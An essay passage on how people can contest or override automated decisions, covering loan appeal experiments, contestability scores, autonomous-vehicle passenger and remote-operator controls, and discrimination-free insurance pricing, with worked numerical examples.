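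The collective complaint led to a larger fine than any single driver could have obtained, and it let regulators investigate how the system treated drivers in general. But the case took six years, and the fine doesn't repay anyone's lost earnings. The violation was the lack of human review, so Uber could meet this objection by having staff properly review each deactivation while keeping the same minimum rating. Drivers who think the minimum is too high, or that customer ratings shouldn't decide who can work, would need a different challenge.

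### Whether a right to challenge makes decisions seem fairer

Laws tend to treat explanations, human review and appeals as a package. In their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues separated them. They recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 267 people, each of whom read about a bank refusing a loan to a person called Kim. There were 24 versions of the story:

- The bank either explained how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to approval, or listed only the information it had used.
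- The software either decided alone or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either couldn't appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to make a new decision from the original information.
- The loan was either for a home or for a holiday.

Participants rated how fair the information and the procedure were on scales from −3 to 3. Explanations made the information seem fairer and accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. A right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer and accounted for about 14%. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and a further test gave moderate evidence that it had none. The purpose of the loan didn't change any of these effects. How fair people found the procedure predicted their overall judgement much better than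 how fair they found the information did.

Oversight's lack of effect is surprising, because 75 participants used their written comments to ask for more human involvement. They may have wanted somebody to talk to, which an employee who checks uncertain cases in the background doesn't provide. In an exploratory analysis, oversight even made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

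The two kinds of appeal did about equally well overall, but neither made people feel that Kim had much of a say. The average rating for having a voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 and −0.65 with one, but stayed negative. Ratings for influence over the outcome were also negative. This may be partly because neither appeal offered a way to change the weights, which nearly half the people in the preliminary study had wanted to contest. One appeal sent new information back to the same system, and the other had a new person review the old information.

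There are reasons to be cautious about the benefit of appeals. Participants in the version without an appeal read that Kim couldn't appeal because of time constraints, which may have seemed worse than if the bank had said nothing. Participants also never learned how an appeal turned out. The experiment measured how fair the process looked, so a bank could get the same improvement by advertising an appeal process even if no appeal ever succeeded.

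### Scoring a system's contestability

An organisation that wants a more objective measure than people's impressions can use the Contestability Assessment Score from Moreira and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on a questionnaire the organisation completes about its own system. The score is a weighted sum of eight property scores, each divided by its maximum. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability of decisions, and safeguards against retaliation have weights of 0.12 each. Adapting in response to challenges and auditing have 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and quality of explanations have 0.07 each.

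In Moreira and colleagues' main example, a hospital uses software to diagnose chest X-rays. Doctors can challenge a result, but patients can't, and nobody tells patients that they have a right to. There is no formal appeal process. The system still scores 0.551. The researchers describe its safeguards as minimal but give it the full 0.12 for them, because safeguards can only be scored as absent or present.

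One set of possible improvements, rated highly feasible, includes telling patients about their rights and creating formal appeals. These changes would raise the score for ease of contestation from 0.014 to 0.035 and leave openness unchanged. Replacing the model with one that is explainable by design would add 0.15, about seven times as much, even if patients still had no way to appeal.

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for any weakness. A system that is fully explainable, perfectly logged and externally audited, with excellent explanations, would score 0.59 even if nobody could contest its decisions. The hospital scores lower, although at least its doctors can object. Moreira and colleagues give explainability the most weight because the other properties depend on it. That is a good reason to require explanations, but not to let them replace an appeal. It would be better to set a minimum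 for each essential property, such as an appeal route that affected people can use and a reviewer who can change the result.

The published figures are also inconsistent. With a second set of changes, the hospital's total is 0.927, which includes 0.120 for openness. But the raw score for openness is 1 out of 2, which counts for 0.060 everywhere else in the comparison. Either the raw score should be 2, or the total should be 0.867.

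Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective and suggest letting the people concerned help set the weights. Their questions are more useful than the total score. The ten yes-or-no questions about how easy it is to contest a decision include whether a person can complain in her own language, get help, have fees waived and know when to expect an answer. An organisation can check each of these and fix what is missing without calculating a score.

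### What successful appeals reveal about errors

The share of appeals that succeed is not a reliable estimate of the share of decisions that were wrong, though organisations and their critics both like to cite it. People with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and some of them never do. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them appeal, and 100 win. Those figures fit an error rate of 5%, if the lender wrongly refused 500 people and one in five of them appealed. They also fit an error rate of 40%, if it wrongly refused 4,000 people and only one in 40 of them appealed, because the rest didn't understand the refusal letter or had no time.

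Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, these appeals show only that at least 100 refusals were wrong and at least 100 were right. The other 9,800 refusals could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anything from 1% to 99%.

The lender can estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong by having reviewers examine a random sample of them. It should mix these cases in with real appeals so that the reviewers apply the same standard to both. If 20 out of 400 turn out to be wrong, the error rate among unappealed refusals is about 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. That would mean about 490 wrong refusals in addition to the 100 successful appeals, which together make up 5.9% of all refusals. The lender should write to everyone in the sample whom it wrongly refused and look for others with the same problem.

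It also needs to sample its approvals, because people rarely appeal against getting a loan they can't afford.

A low success rate is just as ambiguous. The decisions may be good, the reviewers may be deferring to the software, or people may be objecting to something the reviewers can't change. If reviewers apply the existing threshold, everyone who complains about it loses, and the lender's statistics count those refusals as correct. The lender should therefore report results separately for each ground of challenge, and count complaints about a weight as undecided until someone with authority over it has answered them.

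## Driving: what passengers, drivers and remote staff may change

A taxi driver feels the same bends as the passenger and doesn't want to be sick either, so a carsick passenger gets some help even if she says nothing. Htike, Papaioannou and colleagues point out in *Fundamentals of motion planning for mitigating motion sickness in automated vehicles* that a driverless car has no one to do this. Its software has to predict nausea and plan around it, and the passenger needs a way to correct the software when it gets this wrong.

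### Planning around nausea

Slow swaying causes most carsickness. The worst frequencies are between about 0.1 and 0.5 hertz, or one back-and-forth every two to ten seconds, and cars produce them in bends and stop-and-go traffic. Engineers measure this motion with the *motion sickness dose value*. They filter the car's acceleration to keep mainly those frequencies, square it, add up the squares over the journey and take the square root. For a steady filtered acceleration *a* lasting a time *T*, the value is *a*√*T*.

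Gentler driving therefore reduces the dose even though the trip takes longer. Sideways acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, so driving through the same bends 10% more slowly reduces it by 19% and takes 11% longer. The dose falls by about 15%, ignoring the change in frequency.

Htike and colleagues used this measure to plan the speed of a simulated car along 12.2 kilometres of straights and bends. They minimised a weighted sum of journey time and predicted illness, which runs from 0 (feeling fine) to 3 (absolutely dreadful), and varied the weights. Four of the resulting driving styles look like this:

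| Style | Weight on sickness | Journey time | Predicted illness | Illness avoided per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.6 min | 1.85 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.6 min | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 14.4 min | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 17.0 min | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The first two extra minutes reduce sickness about three times as much per minute as the last two and a half. A passenger who would feel quite ill in style 1 might happily accept style 2 but see no point in style 4.

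Each extra minute of travel also reduces motion sickness by less than the one before, so a comfort slider could reach all four driving styles. Htike and colleagues took the lack of dents in their front as a sign that the weighted sum works well, but a weighted sum misses any option in a dent. To check for dents, engineers could cap the journey at 12 minutes, then 13, and so on, looking for the least sickening drive under each cap.

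In the same simulations, lowering the car's top speed from 40 to 20 metres per second in style 1 added 1.6 minutes but reduced predicted illness only from 1.87 to 1.77. Switching to style 2 added two minutes and reduced predicted illness by 0.49. A "slow down" button should therefore soften braking and cornering as well as lower the top speed, because lowering the top speed alone would delay the passenger and leave her almost as sick.

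These are predictions for a car alone on a smooth, flat road. Jain, Kumar and colleagues tested a similar planner on 16 people in a moving simulator (*Optimal Trajectory Planning for Mitigated Motion Sickness*, 2023). Each person took the same winding 16.7-kilometre trip twice, at least a week apart, answering quiz questions on a tablet without looking out. One drive was gentle and lasted 45 minutes, and the other was ordinary and lasted 30. By the end, average sickness ratings were 65% lower on the gentle drive, and all 16 people felt better on it. Seven had to stop the ordinary drive because they were becoming nauseous, compared with one on the gentle drive.

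Fifteen more minutes is a lot for a half-hour trip, and the ordinary drive was rather rough. Its driver model followed the middle of the lane and barely slowed for corners, which Jain and colleagues admit isn't how people drive. According to *Does the testing environment matter?* (2026), the slowest motions provoke the most sickness but are weaker in the simulator than on the road. People might therefore be sicker in a real car on either drive.

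A fairer comparison is with good human drivers. *Mitigating Motion Sickness with Optimization-Based Motion Planning* reports that a planner reduced the squared dose by 32% compared with the best driver measured on the real road that the simulation copied. This is a reduction of about 18% in the dose itself, which is useful but much smaller than 65%.

Some evidence also comes from real traffic, although with people driving. Xie, Hu and He (2026), in *Design and Validation of a Driver Guidance System*, gave drivers a screen that warned them when their acceleration was likely to make a passenger sick. They chose 16 drivers with risky habits and 16 passengers who get sick easily. With the screen on, passengers were less likely to report even mild sickness during a 30-minute city drive. The distance covered didn't change significantly, so the relief may have taken little extra time. However, the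 sickness dose didn't change significantly either, and a study of 16 pairs could miss a modest change in distance or dose.

The choice of road may affect passengers' comfort more than driving style does. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort in Car Passengers* (2022) found that the type of road was the main cause of discomfort and concluded that route planning would be decisive for driverless cars. A car should therefore offer a sick passenger a straighter route as well as gentler driving.

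### Requests a car can grant at once

Jain and colleagues point out that no single weight would suit everyone, and a standard questionnaire about past motion sickness didn't predict who got sick in their simulator. It would be better to let the passenger adjust the trade-off during the ride, as *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (2020) proposed.

The car can usually grant a passenger's request for a gentler ride immediately. It can start braking earlier for the next bend, and if she changes her mind, she has lost only a minute or two. Sometimes the car must wait briefly, such as when it is halfway through overtaking or joining a motorway, and it should then tell her that it will slow down afterwards.

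Stopping takes longer. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. It also needs somewhere to stop, and the nearest lay-by may be several kilometres away. The car can still accept the order at once, slow down, and tell her where and when it will stop. It should distinguish "I want to get out" from "something is wrong", because a fire on board may justify stopping on the hard shoulder when ordinary nausea may not.

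A change of destination is easy to carry out but easy to misunderstand. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a passenger's words, mood, behaviour and circumstances to infer what she wants. It produces a destination and an aggressive, standard or conservative driving objective. They trained it partly on situations described by 226 adults and tested it on 240 real descriptions that were not in the training data. It inferred the trip objective correctly 81% of the time and the driving objective 85% of the time.

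After training, the language model did much better than the 38% and 61% it scored before, but it still got the trip objective wrong in about 45 of the 240 cases. The car should read a new destination back to the passenger before it turns round. It needn't ask before driving more gently, since a mistake would only make the trip a little longer.

A car can also learn a regular passenger's preferences. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares pairs of past drives, assumes that the passenger preferred the one during which she seemed happier, and adjusts its weights for speed, smoothness and sickness. In tests on three invented passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to sickness, average happiness scores improved in seven of the nine cases. However, each drive lasted at most a minute on a straight motorway,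 which is unlikely to make anyone carsick.

One of the invented passengers, Zoey, is perfectly content until her symptoms reach a certain level, and then extremely unhappy. Mo and colleagues included her to test whether a weighted sum could represent a threshold, and they report limitations with preferences like hers. A limit on predicted sickness would suit Zoey better. The method also updates its weights only between drives and assumes that preferences stay the same, so it can't adjust for a day when she has a train to catch. Learned weights are a good starting point for the slider, but they shouldn't replace it.

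### Settings that put other people at risk

A passenger's preferences can change how much risk a car takes with other people, even when the weight on collision risk is fixed. Mo and colleagues gave collision risk a fixed weight of 0.5 and divided the other half among the passenger's three preferences. These were equal at first, so collision risk counted three times as much as speed. If the software learned that a passenger gave speed 90% of the passenger's half, speed's overall weight would rise to 0.45 and collision risk would count only 1.1 times as much. The car would then accept more risk to save the same amount of time.

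A separate safety supervisor in the same system checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan and replaces commands that seem likely to cause a collision. It stepped in during 1.6% of the learning period, and there were no collisions in the full tests. Mo and colleagues say this isn't a formal guarantee, because the supervisor relies on predicting what other cars will do. So a passenger's comfort slider still needs a separate cap on the risk to others.

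A change that makes a journey faster and more comfortable for passengers can endanger other road users. When Jain and colleagues let their planner move the car up to two metres from the middle of the lane instead of half a metre, it cut corners, reducing the motion sickness dose by about 27% and the journey time by about 16%. But the simulated road had no other users. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so moving two metres from the middle would put it in the path of oncoming traffic or a cyclist.

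Drivers can already buy a car that offers such choices openly. Tesla's driver-assistance software has speed profiles such as "Chill" and "Hurry", and in October 2025 the company added a faster one called "Mad Max". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, said it was asking Tesla for information and that the human driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That month it also opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

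Holding the driver responsible is reasonable when she presses the pedal herself. It is less convincing when she picks a driving profile from a menu, because the manufacturer designed the profile and knows far better than she does how it behaves at a junction. The benefit to her is also often small. For example, driving ten kilometres at 130 km/h instead of 120 saves 23 seconds but gives the car about 17% more energy in a crash. A regulator could let manufacturers offer any profile below the speed limit and require them to show that each one keeps the risk to other people under the same cap.

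Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union must have *intelligent speed assistance*, which reads the speed limit from signs and maps and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator when she exceeds it. She can override it by pressing the pedal harder, or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. The override is useful because the system sometimes misreads signs, and the driver can see that a 30 km/h sign belongs to a side street. But a driver who has read the sign correctly and is in a hurry can override the system just as easily, so it protects pedestrians only as far as the driver allows.

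### Sharing out risk

Someone still has to decide how to divide the remaining risk. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that estimates each road user's risk separately by multiplying the chance of a collision by the harm it would do. The planner then combines principles including keeping total risk low, protecting whoever is worst off and treating people equally. It can also give less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk.

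A hypothetical car behind a cyclist shows how these principles can disagree. The figures are risks in arbitrary units.

| Option | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Pass wide | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the car has to pass, passing close gives the lowest total risk, but passing wide better protects the worst-off person because it lowers the highest individual risk from 6 to 3. A maximum of 5 per person would also rule out passing close. Waiting is safest by every measure but delays the passenger by a minute or two, so whoever sets the value of her time strongly influences what happens to the cyclist.

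Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed letting passengers choose whom the car should protect. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a dial that runs from protecting others, through impartiality, to protecting the people in the car. The best argument for it is that people disagree in good faith about whom to protect. A woman travelling alone might prefer to be hurt herself rather than have her car hit a child, and a setting imposed by law could stop her from making that choice.

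Gogoll and Müller (2017) reply in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off if each person chooses what is best for themselves. For example, everyone's risk might be 3 if all cars are impartial and 4 if all cars put their own passengers first. A single selfish car among impartial ones might reduce its passenger's risk to 2. Each passenger therefore has a reason to choose the selfish setting, but if they all do, everyone's risk is 4.

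The argument depends on selfish settings raising the total risk, which is plausible but would vary with the traffic. It also applies only to selfish settings. A car could let an adult travelling alone accept more risk to protect other people, but not shift risk onto them. If her children are in the car, she would be accepting the extra risk on their behalf too, so the setting should return to the common rule.

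### Handing the wheel to a driver

A driver can override more than a passenger can, but only if she is ready. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and she may do something else, but she must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car can reach a safe stop without her, but only in the places and conditions it was built for. At level 5, it can drive anywhere.

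In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) distinguish between *delegating* a conflict, which gives someone else responsibility for resolving it, and *transferring* it, which hands over control of the car. For example, a car stuck behind a cyclist could delegate by asking its driver whether she minds waiting, and keep steering while she decides. Rakow and colleagues propose that designers specify in advance which values come first in which conditions, and when the car must hand over. They haven't tested the idea on the road, but it would keep cars from requiring a driver to take the wheel when only her decision is needed.

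UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 systems on motorways, sets out how the car must hand control back to the driver. The car issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing this, except in cases such as a severe fault. Regulators first limited these systems to 60 km/h and later raised the maximum to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

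Ten seconds is not enough time for every driver to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to do so when nothing urgent was happening, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but they can have a hand on the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. A manufacturer should therefore measure how well people drive in the half-minute after a handover as well as how quickly they take the wheel, and should test people who have been reading or dozing.

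A driverless taxi has no driver to receive a transition demand, so the only human overrides during the ride are the passenger's stop request and intervention by remote staff. UN rules for such systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, rely on the manufacturer to document why the car is safe and then monitor it in service.

### When a foot on the pedal counts as an override

In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, dropped his phone near Key Largo, Florida, and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which prevented the car from braking automatically, though it kept steering. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

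In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was speeding and had overridden the system with his foot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal. Later rulings may have changed the outcome.

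A jury's apportionment doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is sound within limits. An override moves responsibility to the operator because she has seen something and decided to act on it. This driver wasn't looking at the road and hadn't made any such decision. He had also overridden only half of the system, and a driver who feels the car steering may well assume that it will brake too.

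Designers can tell the two situations apart fairly often. A firm press on the pedal by someone watching the road is probably deliberate, while steady pressure from someone whose head is below the dashboard probably isn't. In the second case, a car with a camera facing the driver could sound an alarm and prepare to stop. The car should disregard the pedal only when there is strong evidence that the driver didn't mean to press it, because she may need to accelerate out of the way of a lorry.

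### What remote staff can change

Robotaxi companies employ people who help cars remotely. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, explained in *Fleet response* (2024) that a car can send these staff a question along with its camera views, for instance about which lanes are closed at a roadworks. Staff can answer or suggest a path, but they don't steer. The car's software uses the reply as one input among others when it decides how to drive.

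This division makes sense because a video link can lag or fail, and someone who has just started watching may miss a cyclist that the car has tracked for ten seconds. But it also means that remote staff can't steer if the car is wrong about the cyclist, so they need at least a reliable way to stop the car.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm first, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo suspended the service that evening and later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they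 could proceed more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, said it was looking into the incident.

A hypothetical fleet shows why a system that works on an ordinary day can fail suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each send remote staff one question an hour, and the staff can answer 40 a minute. Only about 13 questions arrive each minute, so nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car sends another question after every five minutes of driving. The staff still answer 40 a minute, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes on average and spends 15 of them stopped at a junction. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to five minutes, but few companies will pay for twice as many people just in case the power fails.

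It would be better if remote staff didn't have to answer the same question 800 times. One person can confirm that a district has no power, and the company can send that answer to every car there. Each car also needs a safe default for when no answer comes. A hundred waiting cars can hold up a fire engine, even if waiting seems cautious for each car on its own. So a company should test its remote help with the whole fleet requesting it at once, and agree beforehand with the city's emergency services on who can order cars off the road.

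### What people ask, and what an injured person needs

*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which 17 people watched short videos that they were told came from a self-driving car. After each video, participants could type questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the replies. Participants asked more than 300 questions, and in about 18.5% of them they contested what the car had done, as in "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" Some then asked the car to slow down, or to pull over "if it is safe to do so".

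Four of the six videos showed a crash or a near miss, so passengers on ordinary trips would probably complain less. Another 24% of the questions were about putting things right afterwards, such as whether the car had recorded the other driver's number plate. In a second study, with 83 people, participants understood the car's decisions better when they got a written account and could then ask questions than when they could only ask questions. Molaei and colleagues had noticed in the first study that people often struggled to think of questions. A car should therefore give a short account after any hard braking, without being asked, and then take questions.

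None of this helps a person outside the car. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case that the UN's telecommunications agency calls the Molly problem. A girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her. She has no way to override the car, and with no driver, passenger or witness to question, she can rely only on what the car recorded.

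A person who challenges the car's decision needs a record that covers each kind of mistake she might allege. To show a wrong fact, she needs what the sensors detected and when, which might show that the system classified her as a bin. To show a wrong prediction, she needs the path the system predicted she would take. To object to a weight, she needs the options the planner considered, the risk it estimated for each person, and the speed profile or risk cap in force. To show that the car was operating outside its purpose, she needs its location and the conditions its makers had approved. The log should also include every command from a passenger, a driver or remote staff, and its time, because any of them may share the blame.

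Getting the record can be the hardest part. In the Benavides case, Tesla said that it didn't have certain data from the crash, and the *Washington Post* reported that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Few injured people can afford to hire someone to do this. The law should require manufacturers to preserve the data after any serious collision and give a copy to an independent investigator. The investigator could pass on the relevant parts without publishing where the passenger had been for the past month.

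Logs can also support complaints from people who weren't hurt. Rakow and colleagues describe cyclists who feel intimidated when automated cars pass too close, even though the cars obey the law. They suggest letting people flag such behaviour so that developers can compare the reports with the logs. If enough reports came from the same stretch of road, developers would also know to start recording things they had left out, such as splashing or noise.

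The table shows what passengers, drivers and remote staff should each be able to change. Drivers have the widest powers because they can see the road and are legally accountable for their driving.

| | Passenger without controls | Driver | Remote staff | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Yes, at any time, within the risk cap | Yes | At the passenger's request | Only where comfort affects other people |
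| Speed | Slower at once; faster only up to the legal limit | Yes, and she answers for breaking the limit | Slower, for a hazard or a fault | Sets the limit and approves speed profiles |
| Route | Yes, after confirming a new destination | Yes | Yes, around closures and emergencies | Can close areas to driverless cars |
| Stopping | Can order it; the car picks a safe place | Yes, immediately | Yes, for one car or the whole fleet | Can suspend a service |
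| Risk to others | Can only reduce it | Can only reduce it, except to avoid a worse danger | Can only reduce it | Sets the cap, after hearing from people outside the car |

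## Insurance pricing: departing from the model and disputing the premium

Several other decisions come between an insurance model's prediction and the premium a customer is quoted, and a customer who disputes the premium may be unhappy with any of them.

### From predicted claims to the price

Suppose a model predicts that a driver will cost her insurer $480 in claims next year. The insurer puts her in a class of similar customers with an average prediction of $500 and uses that figure for all of them. It adds $100 for expenses and $25 for profit, which makes $625. Customers like her rarely shop around, so it adds another $35 where the law allows this, for a total of $660. But the insurer limits increases to 5% a year, and she paid $600 last year, so her new premium is $630.

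If she proves that the model should have predicted $460, she may stay in the same class and still pay $630. If the correction moves her to a class with an average of $450, the total before the limit falls by $50 to $610, but she saves only $20 because the limit had already reduced her premium to $630. An explanation of the model alone would not account for either result.

*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) separates three of these decisions: which customers share a class, how to combine their expected costs into one figure, and whether to move money between classes through surcharges and rebates. The $35 comes from a different kind of decision. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin) distinguishes prices that vary with the cost of serving a customer from those that vary with what the customer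 is willing to pay.

According to TNW's *How researchers analyzed Allstate’s car insurance algorithm*, Allstate calculated an "indicated" premium for each customer but proposed to charge a "selected" one, with increases capped at 5.02%. The cap spares people a sudden jump, but it also means that two customers with the same predicted claims can pay different amounts because they started from different prices.

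Insurers and regulators have at least six objectives for a premium. *Accuracy* means each price is close to the customer's expected claims. *Equal treatment* means the price doesn't depend on legally protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin. *Sharing of risk* means lucky customers help pay for unlucky ones, and *affordability* means people can buy the cover they need. The price may also encourage customers to reduce their risk, and the insurer wants a profit.

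Sharing and affordability can conflict. A rich man with a heart condition gains from sharing even though he could pay the full price, while a poor, healthy woman may have to give up her cover if she has to help pay for his. Incentives work only on things people can change. A premium that rises with predicted diabetes may encourage a customer to exercise, but she can do nothing about her family history. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) reports in its literature review that the public tends to accept some sharing as long as prices broadly reflect risk.

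### Where insurers may price by health

The law on raising a premium because of predicted diabetes, as in the EUCA study, varies by country and type of cover. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act bans such increases for health insurance sold to individuals and small employers. Those premiums can vary only with age, tobacco use, location and the number of people covered. Life insurers can generally still price by health.

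British insurers can also price by health, including for private medical cover. If a customer's condition counts as a disability, the Equality Act 2010 requires the insurer to rely on relevant information from a reliable source and to act reasonably. A customer who is only at risk of diabetes may therefore have less protection than one who already has it.

Ireland requires *community rating* for private health insurance, so everyone on the same plan pays the same price regardless of health. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2025) notes that this may not make the whole market fair if the scheme for evening out risk between insurers works badly. An insurer that can't charge sick customers more still has a reason to attract healthy ones, for instance by designing plans that appeal to runners.

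### Why ignoring a characteristic isn't enough

The simplest way to stop a model from using a protected characteristic is to remove it from the data. A hypothetical example shows why this can fail. A city has two equally large districts and two groups, and group membership is protected. In district 1, group 1 makes up 80% of residents, and expected claims are 400 for group 0 and 600 for group 1. In district 0, group 1 makes up 20% of residents, and expected claims are 300 for group 0 and 500 for group 1.

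A model that uses only the district will charge each customer the district's average claims, which are 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = 560 in district 1 and 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 500 = 340 in district 0. Members of either group cost only 100 more in district 1 than in district 0, but the prices differ by 220. The other 120 arises because the model uses the district as a clue to the customer's group. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls this *proxy discrimination*.

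Their remedy, the *discrimination-free price*, is a weighted average of the groups' expected claims, with the same group weights in every district. According to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), the most natural choice of weight is each group's share of all customers. Here each group makes up half of all customers, so the price is 500 in district 1 and 400 in district 0.

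| Customer | Share of customers | Expected claims | Price ignoring group | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1, group 1 | 40% | 600 | 560 | 500 |
| District 1, group 0 | 10% | 400 | 560 | 500 |
| District 0, group 1 | 10% | 500 | 340 | 400 |
| District 0, group 0 | 40% | 300 | 340 | 400 |

The rule lowers premiums by 60 for everyone in district 1 and raises them by 60 for everyone in district 0. Group 1's average premium falls from 516 to 480, while group 0's rises from 384 to 420. The rule is meant to protect group 1, but the fifth of that group who live in district 0 pay more under it.

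Prices also become less accurate. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between price and expected claims grows from 80 to 100. A competitor could exploit this by ignoring group and charging 340 in district 0. Customers there would switch, leaving the first insurer with district 1, where it collects 500 and pays out 560. An insurer would therefore find it hard to adopt the method alone, and a regulator would probably have to require it of all insurers. Lindholm and colleagues list these market effects among their open questions.

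In this example, the insurer collects an average of 450 either way, but that isn't guaranteed. If group 1's expected claims in district 1 were 700, average claims would be 490, but the discrimination-free prices would be 550 and 400, an average of 475. The insurer could make up the shortfall by giving group 1 a share of 56% in the calculation instead of 50%.

It also has to know, or estimate, how claims differ between the groups, and many European insurers don't record customers' sex. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses cases where the insurer has only a privacy-protected version of the characteristic. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative method for several protected characteristics at once.

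Other critics would say that the method doesn't go far enough, because group 1 still pays 60 more on average. Charging everyone 450 would remove that gap. Lindholm and colleagues use an example to show why equal averages may be the wrong test. In their example, expected claims depend on one permitted characteristic, and group membership adds no information about claims. A price that follows that characteristic involves no proxy discrimination, yet it fails three common tests of group fairness. These tests compare the groups' prices overall, their prices among people with the same claims, and their claims among people with the same price.

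It fails the first test only because the permitted characteristic is correlated with group. An insurer whose customers showed no such correlation could keep using the characteristic, while its competitor would have to stop. This is a good argument against imposing the test automatically, but only if the permitted characteristic is acceptable. If people live in district 1 because landlords elsewhere turned them away, a regulator might well object to the remaining 60.

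### Pricing for several objectives

Comparing what each group pays with what it costs the insurer gives a different answer again. In the example, members of group 1 cost an average of 580 and pay 516 when the insurer ignores group membership, so group 0 subsidises each member of group 1 by 64. The discrimination-free price raises the subsidy to 100. To remove the subsidy and still charge one price per district, the insurer would have to charge about 667 in district 1 and 233 in district 0, which few people would call fair.

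Hansen and colleagues measure the effect on groups in this second way, as the average difference between a group's premiums and its expected costs. They also measure how much the mix of groups varies between tariff classes and prove that making this mix more similar eventually forces prices away from expected costs. In the example, fully accurate pricing needs four classes, each containing only one group. Merging the classes with expected costs of 400 and 500 would put equal numbers from both groups in one class, but half its members would pay 50 too much and the rest 50 too little.

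They add that the result depends on which population the regulator considers. The surcharge of 60 in district 0 pays for the rebate of 60 in district 1 only if the districts are equally large. An insurer with 70% of its customers in district 1 would lose 24 per customer, so a rule that breaks even across the whole city could still bankrupt a local company.

Zhang and colleagues offer regulators a single number, α, to adjust. Among customers who differ only in protected characteristics, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest, and the premiums must cover that class's claims. With α at 0.8, the two groups in district 1 would pay about 469 and 586 instead of 400 and 600. But at α = 1, which they describe as pure solidarity, the prices are 560 and 340, the same prices that involve proxy discrimination. They also allow a regulator to treat a proxy such as the district as protected,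 in which case everyone would pay 450. When α is below 1, the insurer may openly charge groups different premiums, which EU law forbids when the groups are defined by sex.

Boonen and colleagues looked for a Pareto front of pricing models, in which no objective can be improved without worsening another, on two sets of motor policies (100,000 and 17,001 policies). Their objectives were accuracy and three kinds of fairness: similar average prices for men and women, similar prices for similar customers, and little causal effect of sex on any one customer's price. Removing sex from the data raised women's predicted costs. In the larger set, women's average prediction went from below men's to above it, because the model used age as a substitute for sex.

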